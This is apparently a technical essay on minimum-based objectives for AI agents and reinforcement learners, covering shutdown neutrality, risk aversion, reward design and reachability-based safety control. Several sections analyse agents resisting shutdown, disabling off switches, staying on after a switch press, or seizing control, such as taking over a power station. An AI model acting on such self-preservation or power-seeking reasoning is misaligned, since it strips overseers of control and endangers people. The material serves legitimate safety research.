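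An indifferent agent may still avoid shutdown, depending on how it breaks ties. If it picks at random among the states that tie for best, it stays on in 90 per cent of cases overall, because nothing distinguishes the off state from the other nine. It also stays on in 90 per cent of cases if it breaks ties by looking only at future scores. That rule stopped a planner from wasting its resources after an accident, so fixing the planner's apathy this way also restores its tendency to avoid shutdown. Only a rule that favours the off state in every tie changes the result much, and even then the agent stays on in 49 per cent of cases.

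Thorstad's objection applies to these figures too. If we split the off state into 81 harmless states and let the agent rest in any of them, the long-run minimum agent avoids them in only 10 per cent of cases instead of 90. We can use the calculation to compare the objectives in a given world, but not to estimate how often real systems would resist shutdown, because the result depends on how we divide the states and because real designers don't choose scores at random.

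### A preference for rest

The nine alternatives above were all states the agent could stay in forever. A working machine usually has to keep moving between states, which puts it at a disadvantage under worst-state objectives. Suppose the agent chooses between one lasting state and a cycle of ten states, again with random scores. Under the long-run minimum, the cycle's value is its lowest score. The lasting state is worse only if its score is the lowest of all eleven, so the agent prefers it with probability 10/11. Under the long-run average, that probability is 1/2 if the scores are distributed symmetrically.

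The left room in Turner and colleagues' example shows the same effect on a small scale. There, the agent can stay in one state or alternate between it and another. Alternating is sometimes worthwhile for a very patient agent that maximises an average, which raises the power of the lasting state from 1/2 to 7/12. Under the long-run minimum, alternating never helps because a second state can only lower the worst recurring score, so the left room is worth exactly as much on average as being off.

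This matters for shutdown because an agent that is off stays in one state forever. If we replace each of the nine lasting alternatives with a separate ten-state cycle, the long-run minimum agent prefers to be off in 76 per cent of cases, while an agent that maximises the average still prefers to stay on in about 64 per cent. The long-run minimum agent would need roughly 620 such cycles before it was more likely than not to stay on. So for this objective, the number of options matters less than whether they let the agent remain in a single state.

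### How the ending is scored

So far, being off has counted as a state with its own score, which repeats forever. A designer might instead treat shutdown as the end of the stream of scores. Under the minimum objective, continuing can then never beat stopping, because extra steps can lower the minimum but not raise it. For example, if an agent has had scores of 6, 8 and 7, stopping keeps its minimum at 6. If every way of continuing carries some risk of a score below 6, an agent that maximises the expected minimum strictly prefers to stop.

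If an agent maximizes the sum of its scores, adding 10 to every score can reverse its preference about shutdown, because ending a stream of positive scores lowers the sum and ending a stream of negative ones raises it. The same change has no such effect on an agent that maximizes its minimum score.

The long-run minimum has no natural value for a stream that ends. Its formula takes the infimum of the scores that remain after a cut, and no scores remain when the cut comes after the stream ends. By the usual convention, the infimum of an empty set is plus infinity. An agent that applied the formula literally would therefore rank being switched off above everything else.

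Giving the off state a fixed score avoids these oddities, but the score is hard to tune. The agent resists shutdown if the score is very low and seeks it if the score is very high. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, warn that an agent that seeks shutdown might misbehave on purpose so that humans switch it off, or do serious harm to make sure that nobody can ever turn it on again. With a score in between, the agent's attitude to shutdown depends on its circumstances. Under the minimum objective, an agent with an off score of 4 has a reason to resist shutdown while it can keep its whole stream above 4. Once it has been in a state scoring 4 or less, being off can't lower its value.

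### Fewer people, fewer complaints

Maximin over persons has the same structure. Under this rule, a population is worth only as much as the life of its worst-off member, so adding a person can lower its value but never raise it. One person living at a level of 9 is as good as eight billion people at 9, and better than eight billion of whom one lives at 8. The rule gives no grounds for objecting to an empty world, because nobody in it falls below any level.

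The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this kind of objection in 1958 against a related view, that we should minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly, and argued that on this view the ruler would have a duty to use it. The view Smart criticised adds up suffering rather than looking only at the worst case, but his objection also applies to maximin.

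One reply is that Karl Popper, who inspired the view, meant reducing suffering to be one of several principles of public policy, alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny. That may defend Popper, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a single objective and nothing else to restrain it. Simon Knutsson has replied that ordinary utilitarianism faces a similar charge, because it would approve of killing everyone to replace them with happier beings. This shows that the rival view has the same kind of problem, but it doesn't solve the problem for the original view.

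Another reply is to score whole lives. A person killed young may become the worst-off person, so maximin over lifetimes can forbid the killing. But it still gives no reason to have children, and it favours a childless world if some future person would otherwise have a worse life than anyone alive today. A designer could also restrict the rule to comparing plans that involve the same people, but it then couldn't rank plans that change who will exist, which include most long-run plans.

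Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a similar danger. An AI that cares only about human welfare and strongly dislikes risk might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even a tiny chance of a worse fate. Forethought, a research organisation that otherwise favours making AI systems risk-averse, concludes that companies shouldn't combine strong risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

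### Agents built to be neutral about shutdown

The minimum agent's indifference to shutdown is a side effect of ignoring everything above its worst score. Thornley and colleagues try to produce neutrality deliberately, by giving an agent preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers an eight-step run in which it achieves more to one in which it achieves less, but it has no preference between any four-step run and any eight-step run, so it chooses between them at random.

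To train this behaviour, they let an agent repeat the same small task many times and reduce its reward for choosing lengths that it has already chosen often. In one of their grid worlds, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. The reward for a coin of value c in run i is

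λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the first two runs were both long. A third long run multiplies the reward by 0.9, and a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Dividing by m means that the best coin in a short run counts as much as the best coin in a long one.

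The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to press the button half the time and collect the best available coin either way. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy has these two properties. Their agents learned both, and didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to collect coins effectively. But these were simple agents in nine small worlds, so the results are only initial evidence about advanced systems.

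The two kinds of neutrality differ most when resisting shutdown uses up resources. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under further plausible conditions, their agents would never give up anything to make one run length more likely than another. An agent with the minimum objective ignores any loss that leaves its score above its floor. Even if it is indifferent to shutdown, it may still use up vast resources to disable the switch, because it gives that loss no weight.

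### Risk as a reason for control

A worst-state agent may also seek control for protection, even if it doesn't want to use the options that control brings. Suppose an agent's lowest score so far is 0.5, and it has a 1 per cent chance of ever getting permanently stuck in a state that scores 0. It can work, which scores 1 at every step, or spend part of its effort guarding itself, which scores 0.6 and cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent.

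| | Expected minimum | Expected long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Guard | 0.4995 | about 0.60 |

An agent that maximises the long-run average chooses to work, because guarding gives up far more than it saves. One that maximises the expected minimum chooses to guard. If it could cut the risk to 0.01 per cent by taking over the local power station, it would have a reason to do so, and it would still have a reason to reduce any risk that remained. Each further gain is smaller than the last, but pursuing it has no downside under this objective as long as the agent's score stays at 0.5 or above. If some risk remains at every step and never shrinks, the expected minimum falls to 0, and the agent has an even stronger reason to remove the source of the risk.

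People are one possible source of risk to an agent, since they can modify it, cut its power or start a war. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. A worst-state agent would do the same to avoid a single bad state, provided that taking control is safer than not doing so. However, an attempt to take control can fail. If failure means a score of 0 and success removes all risk, the agent makes the attempt only if the chance of failure is lower than its chance of scoring 0 otherwise. The agent will therefore accept a riskier takeover in a more dangerous world. For example, an agent with a 1 per cent lifetime risk of scoring 0 rejects a takeover that has a 5 per cent chance of failure, while an agent with a 20 per cent lifetime risk accepts it.

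The same aversion to bad states can lead an agent to switch itself off if shutdown is scored differently. If being off ends the stream, or scores at least 0.5, switching itself off removes all the agent's risk and guarantees a score of 0.5, which is better than anything guarding can achieve.

### Risk aversion and bargaining

Forethought is more hopeful about a different kind of caution. It proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. It recommends the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth and α controls its aversion to risk. With wealth in dollars and α at 0.01, a system prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. Even a system with bad goals would then have a reason to accept a reliable wage of about 10 cents a day instead of attempting a rebellion that might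 fail.

A worst-state agent's α would be far above the range that Forethought recommends. As α grows, the utility function depends increasingly on only whether wealth is above zero, so maximising it is close to maximising the probability of staying above a fixed level. Forethought warns that a system with too high an α would rather steal for a 99 per cent chance of $10 than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Such a system would be reluctant to attempt a takeover but quick to commit small, safe thefts.

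Forethought also considers whether cautious systems might seize power to prevent catastrophes. It argues that they would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. At α = 0.01, $394 gives 98 per cent of the highest possible utility, so a system that expects to be paid even in a bad future has little to gain from a risky takeover. If it had a 90 per cent chance of receiving and using its pay in a catastrophe, it would obey instructions even if they made the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely.

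This answer only partly carries over to a minimum over time. A payment can secure cooperation only if it improves the worst moment, because one that arrives after that moment leaves the minimum unchanged. A guarantee against a state the agent is trying to avoid, such as a promise to keep backups, would be a better offer than money. It is doubtful that people could make such a guarantee credible to an agent that gives weight to every remaining risk.

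A cautious agent can also become reckless when losses stop counting at the end. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise a total but have to stop when a budget runs out. In one example, an AI assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one more answer to give.

| Answer | Possible effects on goodwill | Expected effect | If losses stop at −10 |
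|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the best expected effect. But the user leaves once goodwill reaches zero, so the assistant can lose at most 10 points, and the extreme answer is its best choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this *limited liability*. It encourages an agent to take risks, although the prospect of collecting rewards in later rounds makes the agent more cautious.

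Taking a minimum does not by itself remove this problem. With only one round left, the minimum is that round's score, so an agent that maximises the expected minimum also switches to the extreme answer. An agent that picks the option with the best worst outcome asks for more detail in both cases. For any agent that averages over chance, the designer has to make the ending's score reflect the full loss, including the losses to other people.

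### Setting shutdown to zero

Another proposal, which AI safety researchers have discussed on an internet forum, uses immediate shutdown as a baseline. The designers don't know which utility function is right, so they give the agent a set of candidates. They adjust each one so that the future they expect if the agent shuts down immediately is worth 0. The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across the candidates is highest. It can always get 0 by shutting down, so it acts only if its expected utility is at least 0 under every candidate. This proposal takes the minimum over utility functions rather than over time, but it similarly aims to stop the agent from making anything worse.

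A toy example shows how such an agent can also learn. There are two candidates and three outcomes:

| Outcome | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 |

Without further information, the agent chooses the compromise x₃, which guarantees 3. If it will see a clue that points to the correct candidate 75 per cent of the time, following the clue has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever candidate is correct, so the agent follows it. It doesn't need to know in advance how likely each candidate is.

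The proposal has several weaknesses. If the set contains both a utility function and its exact opposite, any gain for one is a loss for the other, and the agent may be unable to do anything except shut down. If one candidate is much harder to raise above 0 than the others, the agent may put most of its resources into that one. A wrong candidate could also give the agent a reason to stop people from building a successor that ignores it. Setting zero at the future expected without the agent gives some protection, because that future already includes what people would build. But someone has to estimate that future, and the guarantee holds from the designers' point of view only if the agent knows what they know. The more they tell it at the start, the less it can learn from later clues about which candidate is right.

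The most serious failure is that the agent may keep running after someone presses the off switch. To get useful work from the agent, the designers can add a small weight on one main goal and make a press of the switch count as evidence that this goal is wrong. Suppose the agent has pushed one of the candidates down to −1 while pursuing the main goal, and someone then presses the switch. The agent gives up the main goal, but shutting down now would leave the lowest candidate at −1, while staying on to repair the damage could bring it back to 0. So the agent keeps running. The designers set the value of shutting down at the start to 0, but the value of shutting down later can differ because the agent has changed the world.

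## Can a standard reinforcement learner be trained on a minimum?

A standard reinforcement learner can be trained on a minimum if the designer adds one number, the lowest score so far, to what the learner observes. A standard learner maximises an expected sum of *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and the action taken there. But an agent that maximises an expected minimum sometimes needs to know how low its score has already fallen, and the current state may not reveal this.

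### Two steps that need a memory

Nägele and colleagues show the problem in a world that lasts two steps. In the first step, the agent has no choice and scores 1 or −1 with equal probability. Either way, it arrives in the same state, where it can take a safe action that scores 0 or a risky one that scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The expected minimum over both steps depends on the first score:

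| First score | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1 |

The agent should take the risk after a 1. After a −1 it should play safe, because a good outcome can no longer raise the minimum but a bad one can still lower it. This policy has an expected minimum of −0.15, but an agent that sees only the current state can't follow it. Always taking the risk gives −0.2, always playing safe gives −0.5, and choosing between them at random gives a value in between.

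Changing the rewards for the second step would not help. Each action's reward would still be the same after a 1 as after a −1, so the same action would earn the higher reward in both cases. The difficulty arises only when chance is involved. Without it, the agent can safely ignore its past, as the forward-looking planner can after an accident.

### What ordinary rewards can express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove limits of this kind for several related tasks. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate therefore use a stricter standard, and count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks *all* policies in the right order. They argue that learners in complex worlds rarely find the best policy, so the reward must compare the imperfect ones correctly. The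 two-step example fails even the looser standard of making the best policy optimal, because its best policy takes different actions in the same state.

Skalse and Abate's maximin result concerns the minimum over several objectives rather than over moments in time. The agent has several reward functions, each with its own expected discounted sum, and ranks policies by the lowest of these sums. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces the maximin ranking, so no single Markovian reward does either, unless one of the rewards has the lowest expected sum under every policy, in which case the others never affect the ranking.

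A weighted sum of the rewards can't always reproduce the maximin ranking. Suppose three policies have expected sums of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) on two rewards. Maximin compares each policy's smaller sum, so it ranks the first two equal and the third above them. The weighted sum ties the first two only if both rewards have the same weight w, which makes those policies worth 4w and the third 2w. The third then ranks higher only if w is negative, but a negative w would also rank a policy with (2, 2) below the third, and maximin ranks it above.

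A risk-averse person might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 over a run to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher expected value. Economists usually model this preference by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit of reward adds less value. Skalse and Abate show that Markovian rewards cannot express such preferences, because these rewards can reproduce only those increasing transformations of the total that rescale it or add a constant.

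Neither theorem covers a minimum over time, because it is not a function of one or more totals. But the tasks are difficult for a similar reason. If an agent can collect one unit of either of two rewards at each step, the better choice under maximin may depend on how much of each it already has.

The solutions are similar too. Peng, Tian and Fain study agents that maximise the expected value of a nonlinear function of several accumulated rewards, and derive a Bellman equation that depends on the time and the rewards accumulated so far. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz note that risk-sensitive problems can have a Bellman equation whose values depend on time even when the rules of the world never change. But an agent that maximises the expected minimum over an endless future has to remember only its running minimum, which has finitely many possible values if there are finitely many scores.

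### Paying for each new low

Nägele and colleagues add the running minimum, h, to the state and change the rewards. The reward for the first step is its score. The reward for every later step is min(0, r − h), where r is the new score and h is the lowest score before it. The learner is therefore penalized only when it sets a new low, by the amount the minimum falls.

| Step | Score r | Lowest score before, h | Payment |
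|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | none | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 1, the lowest score in the stream. This works for any stream, because each reward after the first is the change in the running minimum. In the two-step example, after a first score of 1, the safe action gives a reward of −1 and the risky action gives −0.3 on average. After a first score of −1, the safe action gives 0 and the risky action gives −0.1 on average. In both cases, the action with the higher average reward is now the right one.

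Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum of payments equals the expected minimum for every policy, not just the best one. Each run in the original world corresponds to one run with the new states and payments, and those payments add up to the original run's minimum, so averaging over all runs gives the same result in both. Existing guarantees for standard algorithms still apply, including convergence proofs for *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of taking each action in each state and acting as well as possible afterwards. The designer only has to insert a layer between the learning software and the world, without changing the software itself.

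The same approach works for other functions of the scores, such as their maximum or product, though some functions need more than one extra number. At worst, the state has to include the whole history.

Discounting the payments, which standard software usually does, changes the objective. With γ = 0.9, the six payments above add up to 6 − 2.43 − 1.31, or about 2.3, instead of 1. The learner is maximising a discounted average of its *running* minimum, so it benefits from delaying any fall in that minimum. With γ = 0.99, a fall from 9 to 3 lowers the total by 6 if it happens at once but by only 2.2 if it happens 100 steps later.

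The construction also can't be extended to the long-run minimum, because no rewards given along the way can always add up to it. Suppose some reward rule did this for streams of 0s and 1s. If a stream continues with only 1s, its long-run minimum is 1, so the total reward must at some point exceed 0.9. We can then insert a 0, continue with 1s until the total exceeds 0.9 again, insert another 0, and so on. The resulting stream contains infinitely many 0s, so its long-run minimum is 0. But the total reward exceeds 0.9 infinitely often, so it can't converge to 0.

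### How the construction performed in simulations

Nägele and colleagues' main test of a worst-state term uses a simulated lunar lander, which has four actions and flies through random wind. The lander earns rewards for a safe landing and loses a little for using its engines. The researchers also subtract c times the flight's highest speed, to represent the danger of overheating. This is the same as adding c times the minimum of the negative speed, so the objective combines an ordinary sum with a worst-state term.

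They trained the lander with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that gradually makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. For comparison, they trained other landers with a penalty of c times the squared speed at every step. They tried several values of c, with five training runs for each. The landers with the maximum-speed penalty consistently achieved a better trade-off between ordinary reward and top speed.

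This is evidence that a standard algorithm can learn from such rewards. But the two penalties differ both in whether they use a maximum or a sum and in whether they use the speed or its square, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using the maximum. The objective also still rewards landing, since a lander that only minimised its top speed would have no reason to land.

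A second experiment uses the minimum alone. Each square of a small grid has a fixed random score between −1 and 1, and the agent crosses the grid by moving straight or diagonally forward. On 30 grids of three sizes, learners that used the running minimum reached a higher final minimum on average than learners that used a simpler method, and both trained about equally fast. But these grids involve no chance, so the agent doesn't need to remember its lowest score. The experiment therefore shows that tracking the running minimum does no harm, but it doesn't show whether doing so solves the problem it was designed for.

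Optimising the exact objective also does not guarantee good results outside training. In an investment task, Nägele and colleagues trained agents on the exact Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. Their ratio averaged 13.3 on the training years, against 10.5 for agents trained on a common approximation. In the later test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, respectively. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

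### Replacing the sum by a minimum

The cheaper method comes from Cui and Yu, who published it in 2023. As Nägele and colleagues describe it, the learner keeps its original states and rewards, but its update rule takes a minimum instead of a sum:

Q(s, a) ← min( r, highest Q(s′, a′) )

Here, s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. This is the learning version of the planner's worst-state equation. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (2020) uses a similar idea for wireless networks, valuing each choice of next node by the weakest link on the rest of the route. Researchers also use related recursions to train safety controllers, usually with a form of discounting.

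The rule leads to the right choices when outcomes are deterministic, but it can overestimate the value of an action when they depend on chance. Suppose the present score is 5 and the lowest future score is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The lowest score overall is then 0 or 5, so the expected minimum is 2.5. If the learner first averages the future scores, it gets 5, and the minimum of that average and the present score is also 5. It would therefore prefer this gamble to a guaranteed minimum of 4.

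Whether the error occurs depends on when the chance event happens. If the event determines which state comes next, the two possible next states have values of 0 and 10. The rule takes the minimum for each, and averaging over many updates gives the correct 2.5. If the event happens later, the next state's value is already an average, so the rule takes the minimum only after the averaging. The error always overestimates the value of the future.

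The rule also ignores past scores, so in the two-step example it gives each second action one value regardless of the first score. Nägele and colleagues report values of 0 for the safe action and −0.2 for the risky one, so the learner always takes the safe action and gets an expected minimum of −0.5. These figures match a rule that counts the end of the episode as a score of 0, which reduces a final score of 1 to 0. If the end counts as plus infinity instead, the risky action is worth 0.7 and the learner always takes it. This raises the expected minimum to −0.2, still short of the best possible −0.15.

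The routing method avoids averaging too early by recording the weakest link each route turned out to have. But it considers only the links still ahead, so when outcomes depend on chance, it could make the wrong choice after an early low score.

### Recursions for other ways of combining scores

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises these recursions. The method works backwards from a value for the end of the episode, using each score to update a summary of the scores that follow it. For the minimum, the summary starts at plus infinity, and each update takes the lower of the new score and the old summary. Some objectives need several numbers and a final calculation. To find the range, for example, the learner tracks the highest and lowest scores and subtracts one from the other. The method can't handle the median exactly, because no summary of fixed size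 is enough to compute it.

Like Cui and Yu's method, Tang and colleagues' method changes only the update and keeps the states and rewards the same. They see this as an advantage because adding information to the state makes the learning problem larger. However, their guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

Requiring the update to be *contractive* guarantees that the recursion has only one solution. A contractive update moves any two estimates of the future closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The plain minimum fails this condition because, with a present score of 5, estimates of 3 and 4 remain 3 and 4 after the update. This is why the worst-state equation had many solutions for a state that repeats forever.

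Multiplying the estimate of the future by γ before taking the minimum makes the update contractive, but it changes the objective to the lowest of r₀, γr₁, γ²r₂ and so on. If all scores are positive and bounded, these terms shrink towards 0, so every endless plan is worth 0. If the scores are negative, later losses count for less, so the learner again has a reason to delay them.

The recursion for the best policy also assumes that one policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Some objectives break this assumption even without randomness. Suppose an agent wants the narrowest possible range of scores and can continue with either 9, 9 or 3, 4. The future scores alone have ranges of 0 and 1, so 9, 9 is better. But if the present score is 4, the full ranges are 5 and 1, so 3, 4 is better. The minimum doesn't have this problem when nothing is random.

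When outcomes are random, Tang and colleagues' framework can track the full probability distribution of the summary and average only at the end. In the earlier example, the future is 0 or 10 and the present score is 5, so the minimum is 0 or 5 and the average is the correct 2.5. Tang and colleagues leave most questions about the convergence of such learning for later work. They also note that the minimum of expected scores can itself be a useful objective, so the designer has to decide whether the task needs that or the expected minimum. Even a full distribution doesn't include the agent's lowest past score, so the agent still has to treat both cases in the two-step example alike unless that score is part of the state.

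Tang and colleagues tested several objectives in simulations, one of which was another lunar lander. In results averaged over four training runs, the lander trained on its lowest single-step reward descended cautiously and avoided sudden thrust. One trained on the sum of its rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the mission was cut off, because landing and crashing both produced extreme rewards, which increase the variance. The minimum has part of the same problem, since a crash lowers it but the bonus for landing cannot raise it.

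They also compared their method with that of Nägele and colleagues on the investment task. Their method's Sharpe ratio in the test period averaged 1.12, against 0.48 for the other method. But the standard deviations over five runs were 0.92 and 0.79, so the comparison is weak evidence that changing the update works better than changing the state and rewards.

### Few signals and ruined episodes

A learner rewarded only for new lows gets little feedback, because its reward is 0 on every other step. If the scores in an episode are independent draws from the same continuous range, an agent can expect only about four new lows after its first score in a 100-step episode, and six or seven in a 1,000-step episode. Nägele and colleagues found that learning was slow at first in a related task, where the agent was rewarded for the best state it found and episodes lasted many hundreds of steps. They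 suggest starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training.

Exploration makes this worse. Learners typically try some actions at random to discover their effects. Suppose a learner acts at random in one step out of ten, and one random action in twenty leads to the worst state. Only about 8 per cent of 500-step episodes avoid that state. In the rest, the minimum is as low as it can go once the learner reaches that state, so nothing it does afterwards affects its rewards.

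Maximising the highest score has the opposite effect, because a bad step does no harm if a better one follows. Nägele and colleagues argue that this encouraged exploration when they trained agents to simplify diagrams of quantum processes. Agents rewarded for the best diagram they found needed about half as many training steps to reach top performance as agents rewarded for the final one. *To the Max: Reinventing Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that learners trained on their maximum reward outperformed ordinary ones in several goal-reaching tasks. These results don't apply to the minimum, where one bad step can ruin the score for a whole episode.

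The running minimum, h, offers a partial remedy because it affects the rewards but not how the world responds. A learner that can reuse old experience can therefore recalculate each recorded step for other values of h. It can then learn from the later part of a ruined episode what would have happened if h had still been high. If the learner is a real machine, this doesn't undo the physical damage.

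Training episodes also have to end, even if the objective covers an endless future. A crash that ends an episode needs its own low score, or the agent may learn to crash rather than continue.

If an episode ends only because time has run out, the learner can use its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed, but that estimate may be wrong. Suppose the last state repeats forever with a score of 5 and h is already 5. All future rewards are 0, but if the learner estimates their total at −1, its update adds 0 to −1 and gets −1 again, so the error remains. Discounting would gradually correct the error, but it would also encourage the agent to delay its losses.

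## What happened when control systems were trained on their worst safety margin?

One crash of a car, drone or walking robot can matter more than everything that went well before it, so engineers who design controllers for these machines have a practical use for the minimum objective. They score each state by its *safety margin*, which is negative if the machine has failed and otherwise measures how far it is from failing, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle. The best policy keeps the lowest future margin as high as possible, and that lowest margin is the value of the starting state. Some policy can keep the machine safe forever if the value is zero or more, but the machine will fail whatever the controller does if the value is negative.

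Control theorists call this analysis *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, after the type of differential equation that the value satisfies in continuous time. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety controllers for different kinds of robot, gives the discrete-time version. This is the worst-state equation that a planner solves when it knows the rules of its world. The states with a value of at least 0 form the viability kernel.

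The value can be very different from the present margin. Suppose a car is 35 metres from a wall and can only brake, losing 3 metres per second of speed every second. From 12 metres per second it stops after 24 metres, so the value is 11 metres. From 15 metres per second it needs 37.5 metres to stop, so the value is −2.5 metres and the car will hit the wall, although its present margin is still 35 metres.

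To allow for disturbances such as wind or ice, engineers treat the problem as a game. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) sets a controller that raises the lowest margin against an opponent that picks disturbances, within fixed limits, to lower it. The opponent can respond instantly to the controller's moves but cannot foresee them. The objective therefore takes the worst case over disturbances as well as over moments. If ice could cut the car's braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car would need 36 metres to stop from 12 metres per second, and its value would drop from 11 metres to −1. A value of at least 0 guarantees safety against every disturbance within the limits, however unlikely.

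### Why learners discount the margin

Grids of states are practical only for small problems, so *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to find approximate solutions for larger systems.

The plain worst-state equation has many solutions. A planner avoids the wrong ones by starting from V = r and working downward, but a neural network can't do this because it starts from arbitrary values and makes errors throughout training. If it sets the values of a loop of states too low, the equation won't raise them again.

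Fisac and colleagues' recursion solves this by mixing some of the present margin into every update:

V(s) = (1 − γ) r(s) + γ min( r(s), highest V(s′) among the possible next states s′ )

This makes the update contractive, meaning that each round cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the recursion has only one solution. *λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends at once, and only the present margin counts. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value.

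For any γ below 1, however, later losses count for less. Suppose the margin is 5 now and drops to 2 for good after n steps, so the true minimum is 2. One step before the drop, the recursion gives (1 − γ) × 5 + γ × 2 = 5 − 3γ. Each earlier step multiplies the loss by γ again, so V = 5 − 3γⁿ. With n = 10, this is about 3.95 at γ = 0.9 and 2.29 at γ = 0.99. Discounting can therefore lead the learner to choose a larger loss later over a smaller one sooner. At γ = 0.9, it ranks this stream above one that drops from 5 to 3.5 at the next step and stays there, which is worth 3.65.

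The same error can hide a failure. If the margin is 5 now and drops to −1 for good after n steps, V = 5 − 6γⁿ. At γ = 0.9 this is already positive for n = 2, so the learner classifies a state as safe when failure is certain two steps later. Once training has converged, the learner never makes the opposite mistake of classifying a safe state as unsafe, because the present margin is never below the true value and mixing it in can only raise the estimate.

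| γ | Value of a drop to 2 after ten steps | Value of a drop to 3.5 at the next step | A certain failure at −1 looks safe if it is at least this far away | Rounds of updating that cut any error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 2 steps | 44 |
| 0.99 | 2.29 | 3.52 | 19 steps | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2.03 | 3.50 | 183 steps | 4,603 |
| True minimum | 2 | 3.5 | never | – |

A designer can reduce the distortion by raising γ, but learning then takes longer.

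The recursion can also miss a later drop in the margin altogether. Suppose the margin is 3 now, 5 for the next nine steps, and 2 forever after. At γ = 0.9, the value from the next step on is about 3.84, because the long run of 5s dilutes the later 2. This is above the present margin of 3, so the recursion gives exactly 3, even though the worst margin is 2. This happens because the learner averages the future before it takes the minimum, which is also why a simple minimum update overestimates gambles.

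### Keeping the safety boundary in place

Discounting the margins themselves instead makes every endless plan with positive margins worth 0. Akametalu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting an upper bound L from every margin, so that none is positive, then discounting, taking the minimum and adding L back. The result depends on the choice of L, which has nothing to do with safety. With L = 5, the plan whose margin drops from 5 to 2 is again worth 5 − 3γⁿ. With L = 10, γ = 0.9 and n = 10, it is worth 5, the same as if the margin had never dropped.

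El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, build on earlier work by Choi and others and return to discounting the margins themselves. Discounting multiplies a margin by a positive number, which never changes its sign, so the value is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. The discount rate therefore does not move the boundary of the safe set. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update has only one solution, which is the value in the continuous-time theory.

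The method preserves the sign of the value but not its size. Over an endless future, every safe state is still worth 0, whether the machine clears the obstacle by a centimetre or a kilometre. Failures far in the future also get values close to 0. El-Hajj and colleagues use a discount rate of 1 per second in their tests, so a collision five seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent of its depth. A small error in a neural network could move such a state across the boundary between unsafe and safe.

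They tested the method on two small problems without disturbances. In the first, an object on a line has to reach a target position and speed by accelerating in either direction. The learned values closely matched those from a numerical solver, but the object can eventually reach the target from anywhere, so there was no boundary to check. In the second, a car with a constant speed of 1 metre per second has to steer clear of a circular region. The learned boundary was close to the one that an established solver found without discounting.

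These results support the theory in problems that grid methods can already solve. The training relied on a known model of how the object and the car move, rather than trial and error. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether their updates always converge when a neural network stores the values.

### Giving a safe machine something to do

A drone that only maximises its lowest safety margin has no reason to deliver a parcel. If its designer requires only that the margin never fall below 0, all policies that keep the drone in the viability kernel are equally good. Designers usually add a task reward to choose among these safe policies.

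One arrangement is a *safety filter*, which lets a task controller act freely and overrides it only when safety requires. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a filter that intervenes when the computed guarantee requires it or when new observations make the guarantee less trustworthy. In a test, a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, learned a suitable controller by trial and error without crashing. It also retreated safely from a strong disturbance during flight, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple moving point.

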